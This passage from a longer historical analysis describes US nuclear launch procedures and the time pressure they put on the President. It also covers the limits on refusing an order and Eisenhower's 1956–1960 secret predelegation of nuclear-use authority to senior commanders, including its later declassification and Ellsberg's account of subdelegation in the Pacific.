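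When a warning looks serious, officers start a conference call and add more senior people as the situation worsens. In a massive attack with no preceding crisis, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer in charge of the war room would probably bring in the President at once. The war room contacts the White House Military Office, which puts him on a secure line whether he is in the bunker under the East Wing, aboard an aircraft or in his motorcade.

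The Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other senior advisers should also be on the call, but they may miss it. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents, some involving North Korea, the notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined, which left the President alone with the head of Strategic Command.

An order would still be valid without the advisers, because everyone on the call except the President can only advise. General John Hyten described his job that way when he headed Strategic Command, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Advisers can argue with the President, but he can ignore them or not ask. The Service writes in a later version of the same briefing that if he decides to use nuclear weapons, military leaders must transmit and implement the order.

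### Choosing a strike and proving who ordered it

A military aide, usually a major or a naval lieutenant commander, follows the President everywhere with a 40-pound briefcase known as the football. It contains the "black book" of prepared strike options. Jimmy Carter complained that the original book was too dense to use in a hurry, so officials reduced it to a simpler list, which one former aide likened to a Denny's breakfast menu. Knight-Boyle writes that the football also holds secure communications equipment, but a caption in Blair's article states that it doesn't.

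Preparing the menu of strike options takes years. The President sets out what he wants nuclear forces to achieve if deterrence fails, and the Secretary of Defense and the chairman turn this into instructions for planners. The planners pick targets and match weapons to them, while lawyers check each option against the law of armed conflict. The planners then keep revising the plan, for example by removing any missile silos that Russia dismantles under a treaty.

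The President can also decline to strike, wait for the attack to land, or ask for an option that isn't in the book. Planners can put together a small strike fairly quickly, but in a crisis they would have no time to build one with hundreds of weapons for new objectives. Lawyers at Strategic Command, the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office also review a new plan, which adds to the delay. Unlike choosing an option from the book, asking for something unusual therefore means waiting for people who may object to it.

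To give the order, the President has to prove who he is with a plastic card, the "biscuit", which bears a random code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates daily. Officers in the war room challenge him, he answers from the card, and they compare the codes, all within a few seconds. A match shows that the caller is the President, but not whether he is well informed, sober or acting lawfully.

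The card can also go missing, which leaves the President with full authority but without the usual means of proving it. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with the card in a pocket. The FBI later recovered it from a hospital trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months.

Blair describes the conference as the advisers' last chance to change the President's mind. Officers in the war room listen in and start preparing the launch order as they hear which way the conversation is going. Once the President has authenticated his identity, they convert his choice into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters. It specifies the strike plan and launch time, and includes authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle thinks they could transmit it within a minute of the President's order,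 while Blair allows a couple of minutes.

Launch crews then compare the message with a sealed card from their own safe; the President's card is no longer used. A match shows only that a command post sent the message, because, as Blair points out, only the war room and alternates such as Strategic Command hold the codes in it.

This makes the war room the last place where anyone could stop an order to the whole force by not sending it. An enemy could not count on stopping the order by destroying the room, because an E-4B command aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes and take over. A smaller aircraft, the E-6B, backs up Strategic Command. Its crew can relay the order or launch the silo missiles from the air if the underground launch centres are out of action.

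### What the crews do

The silo missiles, Minuteman IIIs, are grouped into squadrons of 50. Each squadron has five launch crews of two officers. After checking the message, a crew enters the number of the strike plan, which points the missiles at their targets (in peacetime they are aimed at open ocean). The officers unlock the missiles with the codes they have received, then turn their keys together at the set time.

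That counts as one crew's vote, and launching the squadron takes two. A single rogue crew therefore cannot fire the missiles, which serves the "never" half of the always/never dilemma. The two-vote rule also serves the "always" half, because the missiles will still launch if the other three crews are dead or refuse. Knight-Boyle notes that six officers could refuse without preventing the launch. Four officers could prevent it if each were in a different crew, since only one vote would remain, but they would have to decide independently, in different bunkers, within a couple of minutes.

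On a submarine, the captain and his executive officer open a safe to get the key needed to launch the missiles, and a launch reportedly takes four officers. The missiles are ready about 15 minutes after the order. According to Blair, if nobody had raised the alert level beforehand, the submarines would surface to confirm the order was valid.

Bombers are much slower than missiles. Crews no longer keep them loaded and ready to take off unless ordered to, and from American bases they need about eight hours to get near the borders of their target countries, which leaves hours to change the decision. Kehler told the Senate that the President retains the ability to terminate nuclear operations, but this can only apply to weapons that have not yet left or to aircraft still on their way, because nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight. Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the hearing, put the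 point of no return earlier, saying that no one can revoke the order once the President has given it and officers have verified it, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

Senator Tom Udall observed at the hearing that the President is the only exception to the two-person rule in the nuclear chain of command.

### How the minutes go

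Suppose that Russia launches long-range missiles at the American silos. Public figures from Blair and Knight-Boyle give this timeline:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave Russia, and satellites detect them almost at once |
| A few | Warning teams report, and the President may hear for the first time |
| About 10 | Ground radars can begin to confirm the attack |
| About 25 | Last moment to order the silo missiles out |
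| About 30 | Warheads begin to land |

The 25-minute mark follows from Blair's estimate that as many as 400 silo missiles could be launched within five minutes of the President's order. If he waits for radar data, he has at most 15 minutes left to decide. In practice he has less. The usual estimate is under ten minutes, which implies that at least 15 of the first 25 minutes are spent detecting and assessing the attack, finding him, connecting the call and briefing him.

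Launching from a submarine near the coast would halve the missile's flight time to about 15 minutes. Subtracting the same five minutes puts the deadline at minute 10. If word takes four minutes to reach the President, he has six minutes for both the briefing and the decision, which matches Blair's figure. Reagan was appalled by the idea: "Six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope". The President's life may also be in danger, because Washington could be among the targets.

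The President can still say no, or wait and rely on the submarines. But everyone on the call expects him to authorize a response at once, and Blair describes the exercise as acting out a prepared script. General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that the people who ran operations never accepted this and built a process that "powerfully biased" the President toward launching before the first warhead arrived. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, but according to Blair, exercises still put presidents under the same pressure as of 2018.

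### When the President wakes the military

Feaver asked the senators to distinguish two situations. In one, the military wakes up the President because an attack is coming or has begun. He alone decides, with only minutes to do so, and Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever he ordered. In the other, the President wakes up the military, perhaps saying "I am angry, and I want something done". No missiles are in the air, so no one has to hurry.

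The steps are the same in both cases, but without a deadline officers can use each one to ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would first have called his own operations centre to find out why the President was waking him to ask about nuclear weapons. He would then have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If not, Kehler thinks the officer who takes the President's call should ask for more information and bring in other advisers rather than say no.

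Feaver concluded that a president in this position would need the cooperation of many people, all of whom would slow him down. Blair fears that a president could railroad his commanders into a first strike and have it carried out quickly. Both views are plausible because they differ over how people would behave. Only a few people stand between the President and the crews: the aide with the football, the head of Strategic Command if he is on the call, and the officers in the war room. Once the President has authenticated, no device makes them wait, so any delay depends on their training and nerve.

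Kehler's questions would probably work best against an order that comes on an ordinary day for no reason, the kind he finds least likely. He thinks a president is far more likely to raise nuclear use during a crisis or regional war with a nuclear-armed enemy, or in a regional war that has grown beyond what anyone expected. The president would then already have what Kehler calls an "entering argument" for discussing it, and the first two questions would be easy to answer.

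Senator Ron Johnson pressed Kehler on what would happen if he told the President he was not ready to proceed. Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief who testified alongside him, said the President would probably tell the Secretary of Defense to order the commander to comply, and would replace one of them if the commander still resisted. McKeon called this a constitutional crisis. The President may not need the commander, because the war room normally sends the order straight to the crews.

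### Officials who inserted themselves

James Schlesinger tried to add a step to this procedure in 1974, when he gave instructions to check with him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon issued a nuclear order. Mark Milley tried to do the same in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, when he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from Trump. Around the same time, he also phoned his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not planning a nuclear attack.

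Milley had the better procedural case. He told Congress that the chairman's job in the decision conference includes making sure the President is "fully informed" about what a launch would mean. Officers who called him would only have been following the written procedure. Kissinger, as Secretary of State, could advise a president on nuclear use but had no role in approving an order.

Knight-Boyle points out that the officers had no duty to obey Schlesinger's or Milley's instruction to call him first, and that even if they had called, he might have had no legal or practical way to stop the order. Either instruction would have worked only if someone in the war room had held back the message while trying to reach him. Neither Nixon nor Trump ordered a nuclear strike, so the instructions were never tested.

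### The duty to refuse

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile launch duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Nobody inside a launch centre can answer his question. Kehler, who spent much of his early career in one, told the senators that he had no way of knowing whether a target was lawful and relied on the people above him. McKeon said the system is meant to leave that judgement to the Secretary and the four-star commanders, not to a 23-year-old lieutenant. If crews stopped to investigate each order, the weapons could not be used in time, and an enemy might count on their hesitation. Senator Marco Rubio warned against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disliked.

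So the duty to refuse falls in practice on a few senior officers. Kehler said a lawful order must come from someone with the authority to give it and must comply with the law of armed conflict. A president's order automatically meets the first requirement. The second depends on whether the strike is militarily necessary, distinguishes between military targets and civilians, and does no more civilian harm than its purpose justifies.

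Senator Todd Young asked whether an officer must think that no reasonable person could find the strike proportionate before refusing an order, or whether some lower standard is enough. Neither Kehler nor McKeon could name a standard. Feaver added that officers presume an order from competent authority to be legal. The penalties also discourage refusal. The maximum for refusing an order that turns out to be lawful is five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

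An order is not illegal just because the president consulted no one before giving it. Corker asked Kehler about an order that came by telephone during a tense period, without discussion in the National Security Council. Kehler replied that he had never thought he needed to vet orders through the Council. He would have asked his own lawyers and consulted the Secretary and the chairman before deciding whether the order was lawful.

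The lawyers might not agree on whether a strike is legal. The senators, worried about a strike on North Korea, asked the witnesses about one. McKeon, a lawyer, was firm that a preventive war there would need a vote of Congress. Feaver, who is not a lawyer, suggested that the unfinished Korean War and later United Nations resolutions might already supply some legal authority. The two witnesses differed even with weeks to prepare, so a general on a conference call would have trouble being certain enough to defy the President.

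Refusal still offers some protection against an unlawful order, but none against a disastrous order that is lawful. An order to bomb a country at peace, for no stated reason, would give the officers in the war room good grounds to refuse, and it would go through only if several of them failed to do so.

### Machines in the chain

Feaver told the Senate that engineers had been able for decades to build a system with no human in the launch sequence. Every generation of American leaders thought this foolhardy, because people can notice when an alarm makes no sense. The Soviet Union went further toward automatic retaliation. In the United States, machines already do much of the work before and after the President's decision, from processing satellite data to transmitting the order. The older equipment was largely safe from cyberattack because it had no connection to the internet. Knight-Boyle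 expects the network to become more vulnerable as the military modernizes it.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The following month, the US defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 made it American policy that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

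The two commitments overlap, but Biden and Xi spoke of the decision itself, while the clause in the act also concerns what happens after the President has decided. Neither clearly settles how far software may shape the warning the President receives before deciding. If a program rated an incoming attack as near certain, a human would still formally make the decision, but a president with six minutes and no independent way to check the rating would find it hard to overrule.

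The joint statement is also only a political promise, with no inspections to check whether either side is keeping it. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with it. On 6 July that year China tested a submarine-launched ballistic missile, reportedly after giving the United States little advance notice.

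## Writing advance authority: Eisenhower's instructions, 1956–1960

The steps from warning to launch work only if the President is alive and officers can reach him, and in the mid-1950s Eisenhower could not be sure of either. Between 1956 and 1960 he approved a series of secret papers that gave a few senior commanders advance permission (predelegation) to use nuclear weapons. The earliest covered only weapons fired at enemy aircraft. By 1959 the permission extended to a strategic attack on the Soviet Union, and it also let a commander use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack.

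### Too little time to ask

In August 1954 Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of how technology could help against a surprise attack. Killian's panel of 42 outside experts reported in February 1955. The panel worried mainly about Soviet bombers, and thought that once radar detected them, events would move too fast for air defence units to ask permission to fire. According to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), the panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main armament of American air defence and the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". (The Archive is a research institute at George Washington University that obtains and publishes declassified documents.)

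The United States could also lose weapons while waiting for an order, because bombers on the ground are easy targets. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1956) records that in November 1956 Eisenhower wanted to keep many weapons in "safe reserve", since an attack might destroy the means of striking back if too many were at forward bases. Two years later he told advisers that the bombers at one overseas location might fly only one sortie because the enemy could destroy their airfields immediately. A commander there who spent an hour trying to reach Washington might have lost his weapons before he got an answer.

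The third difficulty was the line to Washington. An attack could destroy either end of it, and in February 1958 Eisenhower learned of another way to lose it. Killian told him that nuclear explosions at very high altitude might have major effects on communication and radar, as Goodpaster (1958), in *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, recorded. (General Andrew Goodpaster was the aide who kept many of these records.)

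### Air defence, 1956

Eisenhower made room in policy for advance authorization before he granted any. On 15 February 1956 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the Secretary of Defense a memorandum on presidential authorization for atomic weapons. A month later Eisenhower took note of it and added a sentence to NSC 5602/1, the paper that set out basic national security policy. The paper already stated that the military would use nuclear weapons as the President authorized. The new sentence, which Wellerstein's online collection The President and the Bomb reproduces, reads: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President." The decision was still Eisenhower's, but he could now make it in advance. Another paragraph called for consulting allies before nuclear use unless there was no time or the United States or its forces had been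 attacked. Advance delegation was meant for these exempted situations.

Eisenhower approved the first advance permission on 18 April 1956. It let the military use nuclear weapons against an air attack on the United States and its territories, and in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft had to identify themselves. Detailed procedures followed on 7 December, which probably explains why one of the Archive's chronologies dates the approval to late 1956. On 1 January 1957 the Air Force declared the Genie, its first nuclear air defence rocket, operational.

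Air defence was the easiest place to start granting advance authority. A nuclear warhead could destroy a fast, high-flying bomber without a direct hit, and the Killian panel believed that such small explosions, far overhead, would do little harm on the ground. The panel calculated that all the air defence weapons together would have about the same yield as one strategic bomb. In the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), McGeorge Bundy, who became national security adviser under Kennedy, said Eisenhower had believed that the decision to use nuclear weapons was "a very much less serious matter" where they would hit only military forces.

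This belief is hard to reconcile with Schelling's account of the nuclear threshold, in which the threshold holds because nobody makes exceptions for small or harmless-looking uses. It also assumes that the aircraft overhead is an enemy bomber. The historian Christopher Bright, whose research is presented in the Archive's 2010 posting, found that air defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American arsenal in 1961. He suggests they may have been among the most dangerous nuclear arms, because so many units had them and could use them in a crisis without asking permission.

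The permission was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, disclosed it in a magazine interview in September 1957. He said the President had approved his use of any available weapon if a hostile aircraft was in the system. When the interviewer asked whether he would have to wire Washington, Partridge said no, but added that he would probably be on the telephone to people when the weapon went off. The interview drew little attention until the *New York Times* picked it up thirteen months later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on public comment.

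### The authorization of May 1957

Officials meanwhile worked on a broader permission. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020; "expend" was the official word for "use") describes a draft of 6 February 1957. The draft let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the President, or if he judged there was no time to get one. It ruled out using them against minor attacks or to defend minor American forces. The commander was to use only the size and number of weapons he needed, against military targets, and report to the President immediately.

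Some of Dulles's staff supported the most far-reaching part of the plan. On 15 May Smith and Bowie (1957), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, recommended that Dulles accept advance authority for the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, in case a nuclear attack cut off the President.

Eisenhower approved the new authorization on 22 May 1957. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, later went through it clause by clause in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. According to Lay, it kept the air defence permission and added three others. Commanders could use nuclear weapons against an attack on the United States from the sea, to defend American forces abroad or in international waters against forces of the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" (the Soviet Union, China and their allies), and to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

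None of the three took effect at once. The Defense Department first had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and Eisenhower had to approve them, which took another twenty months.

### The drafting dispute

The two departments brought their differences to Eisenhower on 27 June 1958. (Goodpaster's record of the conference is dated 30 June.) Dulles said it would be politically useful to be able to say that the President alone controlled nuclear weapons, but he didn't press the point. The departments disagreed mainly over American forces stationed in other countries. State wanted a commander's right to defend them with nuclear weapons to depend on what the United States had agreed with the host government.

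Dulles expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, according to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001). He thought the allies might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons, or even expel American forces.

Eisenhower seemed less worried about leaks. He said that only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. He was troubled by how far down the authority might go. Giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", he said, though he conceded that the need to respond quickly might require "greater delegation".

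State won the argument about host countries, at least formally. Eisenhower ordered commanders not to use the authority in violation of existing or future agreements with the country concerned. But he also told State to review those agreements and, where Dulles thought it appropriate, to revise any that prevented American forces from defending themselves.

Because the advance authority was secret, crews who received an order under it would not have known that their commander held it. The authority also could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it from attacking Washington.

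In August 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission still had custody of the largest weapons, and its chairman, John McCone, asked Eisenhower whether to hand them to the military. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records Eisenhower's reply that officers had authority to respond tactically if someone attacked the country or its forces. The larger weapons, he said, were for "great retaliatory action, and this is not for military officers to authorize". Yet the authorization he had approved fifteen months earlier covered retaliation. He may have meant only that officers should not order it while they could still reach the President.

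A revised draft reached the White House that month, and Lay found several passages too loosely worded. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that posed "an immediate and vital military threat" to the United States or to major American forces. One of its examples, however, was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack belonged to the Sino-Soviet Bloc. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead, a reasonable question while American troops were in Lebanon. He also noticed that commanders could strike every element of an attacking force, including those on Soviet or Chinese soil. He warned that such defence, with long-range weapons, might amount to retaliation.

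Eisenhower also had questions, and the drafters narrowed the text before they brought it back on 19 December. His son John, a member of the White House staff, recorded that conference in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only when the enemy had used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security adviser, said that they applied to any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas, provided the situation was clear. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, added that commanders could pursue the attackers into any territory, but into the Soviet Union only if it had attacked the United States.

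Eisenhower tested this with examples. If an enemy submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, he asked, would the commander decide he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force? He brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he didn't want anyone to turn into a major war. If China attacked, he could imagine hitting the bases that threatened American forces, but not hitting Chungking with big weapons. Gray answered that commanders would do only enough to remove the local threat. Quarles said the paper laid down principles, and the President would be asked to approve separate instructions for each commander. Eisenhower let the matter pass, but he kept the paper to study instead of signing it.

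Earlier in the same meeting, Eisenhower had approved a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to the forces, but said he felt an increasing lack of control over them. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that dispersal did reduce control, but that weapons a commander didn't have on hand might not arrive in time. The same concern about delay was also the argument for giving commanders advance authority to use the weapons.

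Eisenhower first approved the basic instructions in January 1959 and kept revising them until May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, that the wording must not seem to be "giving license" to use nuclear weapons. He told Gates to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the instructions. The Joint Chiefs' papers for individual commanders date from about December 1959, so some accounts date the approval to late 1959.

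### Who could act, and when

The Joint Chiefs' paper for Strategic Air Command is the least censored of the three published ones. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* calls the officers with advance authority "Authorizing Commanders", and they included the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. According to Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Daniel Ellsberg, a former government consultant, told reporters during Jimmy Carter's presidency that he had also seen written authority for the Pacific commander, in Eisenhower's handwriting. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation after a nuclear attack on the United States.

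The 1957 authorization allowed the authority to pass no lower than the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. Eisenhower later became stricter about *subdelegation*, in which a commander passes the authority to his subordinates. At the December 1958 conference, he wanted specific presidential approval before anyone gave the authority to an officer such as the commander of the Seventh Army, the American field army in Germany.

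Burr's list of attacks that qualified under the final instructions includes a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States. For forces overseas, the instructions required that the enemy attack with "the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (National Security Archive, 2001), so a border skirmish was not enough. The commander on the spot would have had to judge that intention early in a battle.

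How hard a commander had to try to reach the President depended on the type of attack. Bundy's 1964 summary gives the clearest account of the rules. It covers the version Johnson approved that March, which the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) describes as basically the same as Eisenhower's.

| Situation | Duty to contact the President | Permitted response |
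|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from the air or space | None if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets at sea or in the air |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
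| Nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |

In the third row, the qualification about preserving his command meant that an officer whose forces were collapsing could stop trying to telephone if he thought they would not survive another hour.

The written instructions set stricter conditions for retaliation. The President would order it himself unless communications between him and the Defense Department had failed. Officers had to authenticate the attack, by a procedure he had approved, and identify the country responsible. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred.

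One surviving passage in the Atlantic commander's paper is hard to reconcile with that. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to prepare every possible means of communication in advance and to use all of them to find out whether an attack had happened. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. The authentication procedure for retaliation refers back to the same part of the paper. If nothing in the withheld lines adds another test, silence from home would have counted as proof of an attack. A technical failure or a distant nuclear explosion might also cause silence, although only an extraordinary failure would cut every link at once.

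The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the President or someone legally acting for him. The Joint Chiefs told commanders to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". Commanders were to use nuclear weapons only in "circumstances of grave necessity". If the Atlantic commander sent aircraft to retaliate, he had to warn the crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their targets.

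The permission the United States needed to use allied territory varied by country. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) summarizes a 1961 State Department paper that lists the arrangements then in force. The United States needed the prime minister's agreement to use British bases, under procedures that Murphy and Dean (1958) had signed for the two governments. Japan had to give permission before American forces launched combat operations from its territory. In West Germany, South Korea and Okinawa the United States faced "no limitations" on nuclear use.

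### A conventional attack on West Germany

Burr uses a hypothetical case to show what the instructions permitted. Soviet and East European divisions cross into West Germany with tanks, artillery and aircraft, but without nuclear weapons. They overrun most of the American troops there, and the American commander in Europe cannot contact Washington.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* authorized this commander to use nuclear weapons to defend American forces in foreign territory against attacking forces of the Sino-Soviet Bloc. The attack in Germany fits that description. It is not a minor incident, because it is large and plainly intended to destroy the American army there. Gray had confirmed to Eisenhower that the authority applied even if the attackers used only conventional weapons. The commander has tried and failed to reach the President,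 and he may lose the rest of his command if he keeps trying.

The authority was subject to applicable agreements with the host government, "if any". If the 1961 list also describes the position in 1960, no agreement with Bonn limited American nuclear use, so the condition that the State Department had fought for in June 1958 would have given the West Germans no say over nuclear explosions on their own soil.

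The commander could now use nuclear weapons against the invading army and, by Quarles's account, could pursue it into East Germany or Poland. He could not strike the Soviet Union unless it had also attacked the United States, even if Soviet bombers were hitting his troops from airfields there. He also needed the British government's agreement to send aircraft from British bases.

It is doubtful how well these limits would have held, partly because existing war plans did not fit them. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, described a plan in which the American part of NATO's European headquarters gave first priority to an "immediate, automatic" attack on eleven control centres, seven of them in the Soviet Union. A commander acting only on advance authority would have had to remove those seven from the target list while losing a battle. Soviet leaders would also have had to recognise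 his restraint and match it, but in public they rejected the idea of a limited nuclear war.

Once the commander could reach Washington again, his authority would end and the President would take over. By then the commander would have decided to use nuclear weapons, and the President would be deciding how to fight a nuclear war that had already begun.

Eisenhower had reservations about answering a conventional attack this way, but the permission fit the rest of his strategy. American and NATO planners in the 1950s expected to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in Central Europe. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate the risk because he didn't believe the Soviet leaders would choose to destroy themselves by starting such a war.

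### What the government released

The historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the earliest reference to the instructions in 1983, more than twenty years after they were written. In March 1998 the National Security Archive released the first documents, many of them heavily censored. The Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* described the instructions as permission to retaliate after a nuclear attack on the United States. A White House official declined to comment.

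Later that year, after an appeal by the National Security Archive, a government panel that reviews classification disputes ordered the release of the complete 1957 authorization and more of the December 1958 record. On 4 April 2001 the panel declassified most of the basic instructions, which the Archive had first requested in 1993. This allowed Burr to show that the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas.

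Parts of the text remained secret even then. Burr reports that the Defense Department's representative on the panel apparently objected to full release because some passages related to current war plans. The government also withheld the details of who was allowed to know about the instructions. The State Department's published version of the European commander's paper omits the subject line and four full pages. The versions of the individual commanders' papers that the panel released in 1998 were incomplete, and later ones may have replaced them, so historians know the general rules better than the instructions each commander actually held.

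### A hair trigger?

The political scientist Peter Roman called the arrangement "Ike's Hair Trigger" in an article written just before the fuller release of 1998. He asked why civilian leaders had been willing to give up some control over something so important and accept greater risks as a result. The Archive interprets the later documents more favourably. It accepts that presidents allowed almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers, but argues that they tried to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances and wanted the instructions partly to keep a war in Europe from becoming an all-out exchange.

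The record supports the Archive on what Eisenhower intended. He rejected or questioned broad wording in the autumn and winter of 1958, and he was still warning Gates about it a year later. The carrier and *Panay* examples show him trying to make sure that a small attack would not set off a nuclear response. Partridge's permission to fire at hostile aircraft comes closest to what Roman calls a hair trigger.

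But the safeguards lay almost entirely in the wording of the instructions. A commander under attack had to interpret "major", "evident intention" and "grave necessity" as Eisenhower would have done, with poor information and nobody to ask. Nothing in the weapons would have stopped him if he misjudged, because the coded locks came later. The passage about silence in the Atlantic paper suggests that careful drafting had left at least one dangerous loophole. Roman's title understates the size of attack needed to authorize nuclear use, but he was right that Eisenhower had accepted a serious new risk.

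The documents suggest that Eisenhower accepted advance delegation because he did not think he was giving up much control. He was lending authority to a few senior officers he trusted, for a situation in which he might be dead and their forces about to be destroyed. He also believed he could control how they used it by choosing the wording himself and having Gates explain it to them in person. That confidence was partly personal, so the next president could not inherit it with the papers. On 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Goodpaster showed Kennedy the book that contained the instructions, and Kennedy left them in force.

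## How advance authority spread and was withdrawn

On 30 January 1961, ten days into Kennedy's presidency, McGeorge Bundy sent him a memorandum about inherited policies that needed review, including Eisenhower's advance permission for commanders. In a passage that Knight-Boyle quotes, Bundy warned that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the President could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

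Bundy was describing the worst case. The instructions allowed a commander overseas to strike the Soviet Union only if it had also attacked the United States, so by himself he could start only a nuclear battle in a place like West Germany. Whether that battle became a holocaust would have depended on the Soviet reply and the American war plan. The first version of the plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) of 1960, called for massive use of nuclear weapons in the initial attack. The National Security Archive considers this inconsistent with instructions meant to keep a war in Europe limited.

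Kennedy left the instructions in place. He had known of them since the day before his inauguration, when Goodpaster showed him the President's emergency satchel. In his *Memorandum for Record* (1961), Goodpaster noted that Eisenhower had just telephoned for helicopters to make a trial run, and that they arrived in exactly five minutes. Kennedy therefore learned at one meeting how the President could escape a strike on Washington and that commanders could act if he didn't.

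None of these papers explains why Kennedy kept the instructions. The most likely reason is that he had nothing to replace them with. If he had cancelled them and a Soviet attack had then killed him and his successors, the surviving commanders would have had weapons but no authority to use them. He did look into the problem. According to the JFK Library's *National Security Action Memoranda*, he asked General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, for his views on command and control, and in January 1962 Bundy asked the Secretaries of State and Defense to assess Norstad's reply. Norstad was also the American commander in Europe and one of the officers who held the advance authority.

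### Subdelegation in the Pacific

Most of what the public knows about authority passing further down the chain of command comes from Daniel Ellsberg. *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* (Ellsberg 2009) describes his six years of research and consulting on nuclear command, war planning and crises for the Defense and State Departments and the White House. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, he did some of this work for Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. He questioned commanders there on field trips.

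He found that Felt's headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. By his account, Felt had passed his advance authority to the Seventh Fleet and other commanders, and they had passed it to their own subordinates, in each case for use in a crisis if communications failed. The reason for giving Felt the authority also applied to lower commanders, since the fleet could lose contact with Hawaii, and an air base in Korea could lose contact with both Hawaii and Washington.

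The lowest-ranking officer Ellsberg described was a major at Kunsan in South Korea. In 1960 the major had 12 planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and targets in Russia and China. "He felt he could order these planes into action," Ellsberg told reporters in 1977, according to Papers Past.

Ellsberg could not produce his papers to support this. He had copied nuclear documents as well as the Vietnam files known as the Pentagon Papers, but decided to release the Vietnam files first. According to a review of his book *The Doomsday Machine* in the science magazine Undark, his brother hid the nuclear documents in a compost heap and then moved them to the local dump to keep them from the FBI, and a tropical storm wrecked the dump. The book therefore draws on his memory, his notes and documents the government has since declassified.

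Those documents confirm Ellsberg's main claim, that Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance authority. Ellsberg made it publicly two decades before the government released any of the documents. The Pacific commander had a copy of the instructions by 1968, when the Pentagon listed him among the recipients, but there is still only Ellsberg's word that he saw Felt's authority in Eisenhower's handwriting. Felt could plausibly have delegated authority to the Seventh Fleet, because the 1957 authorization let commanders pass it down as far as numbered fleets.

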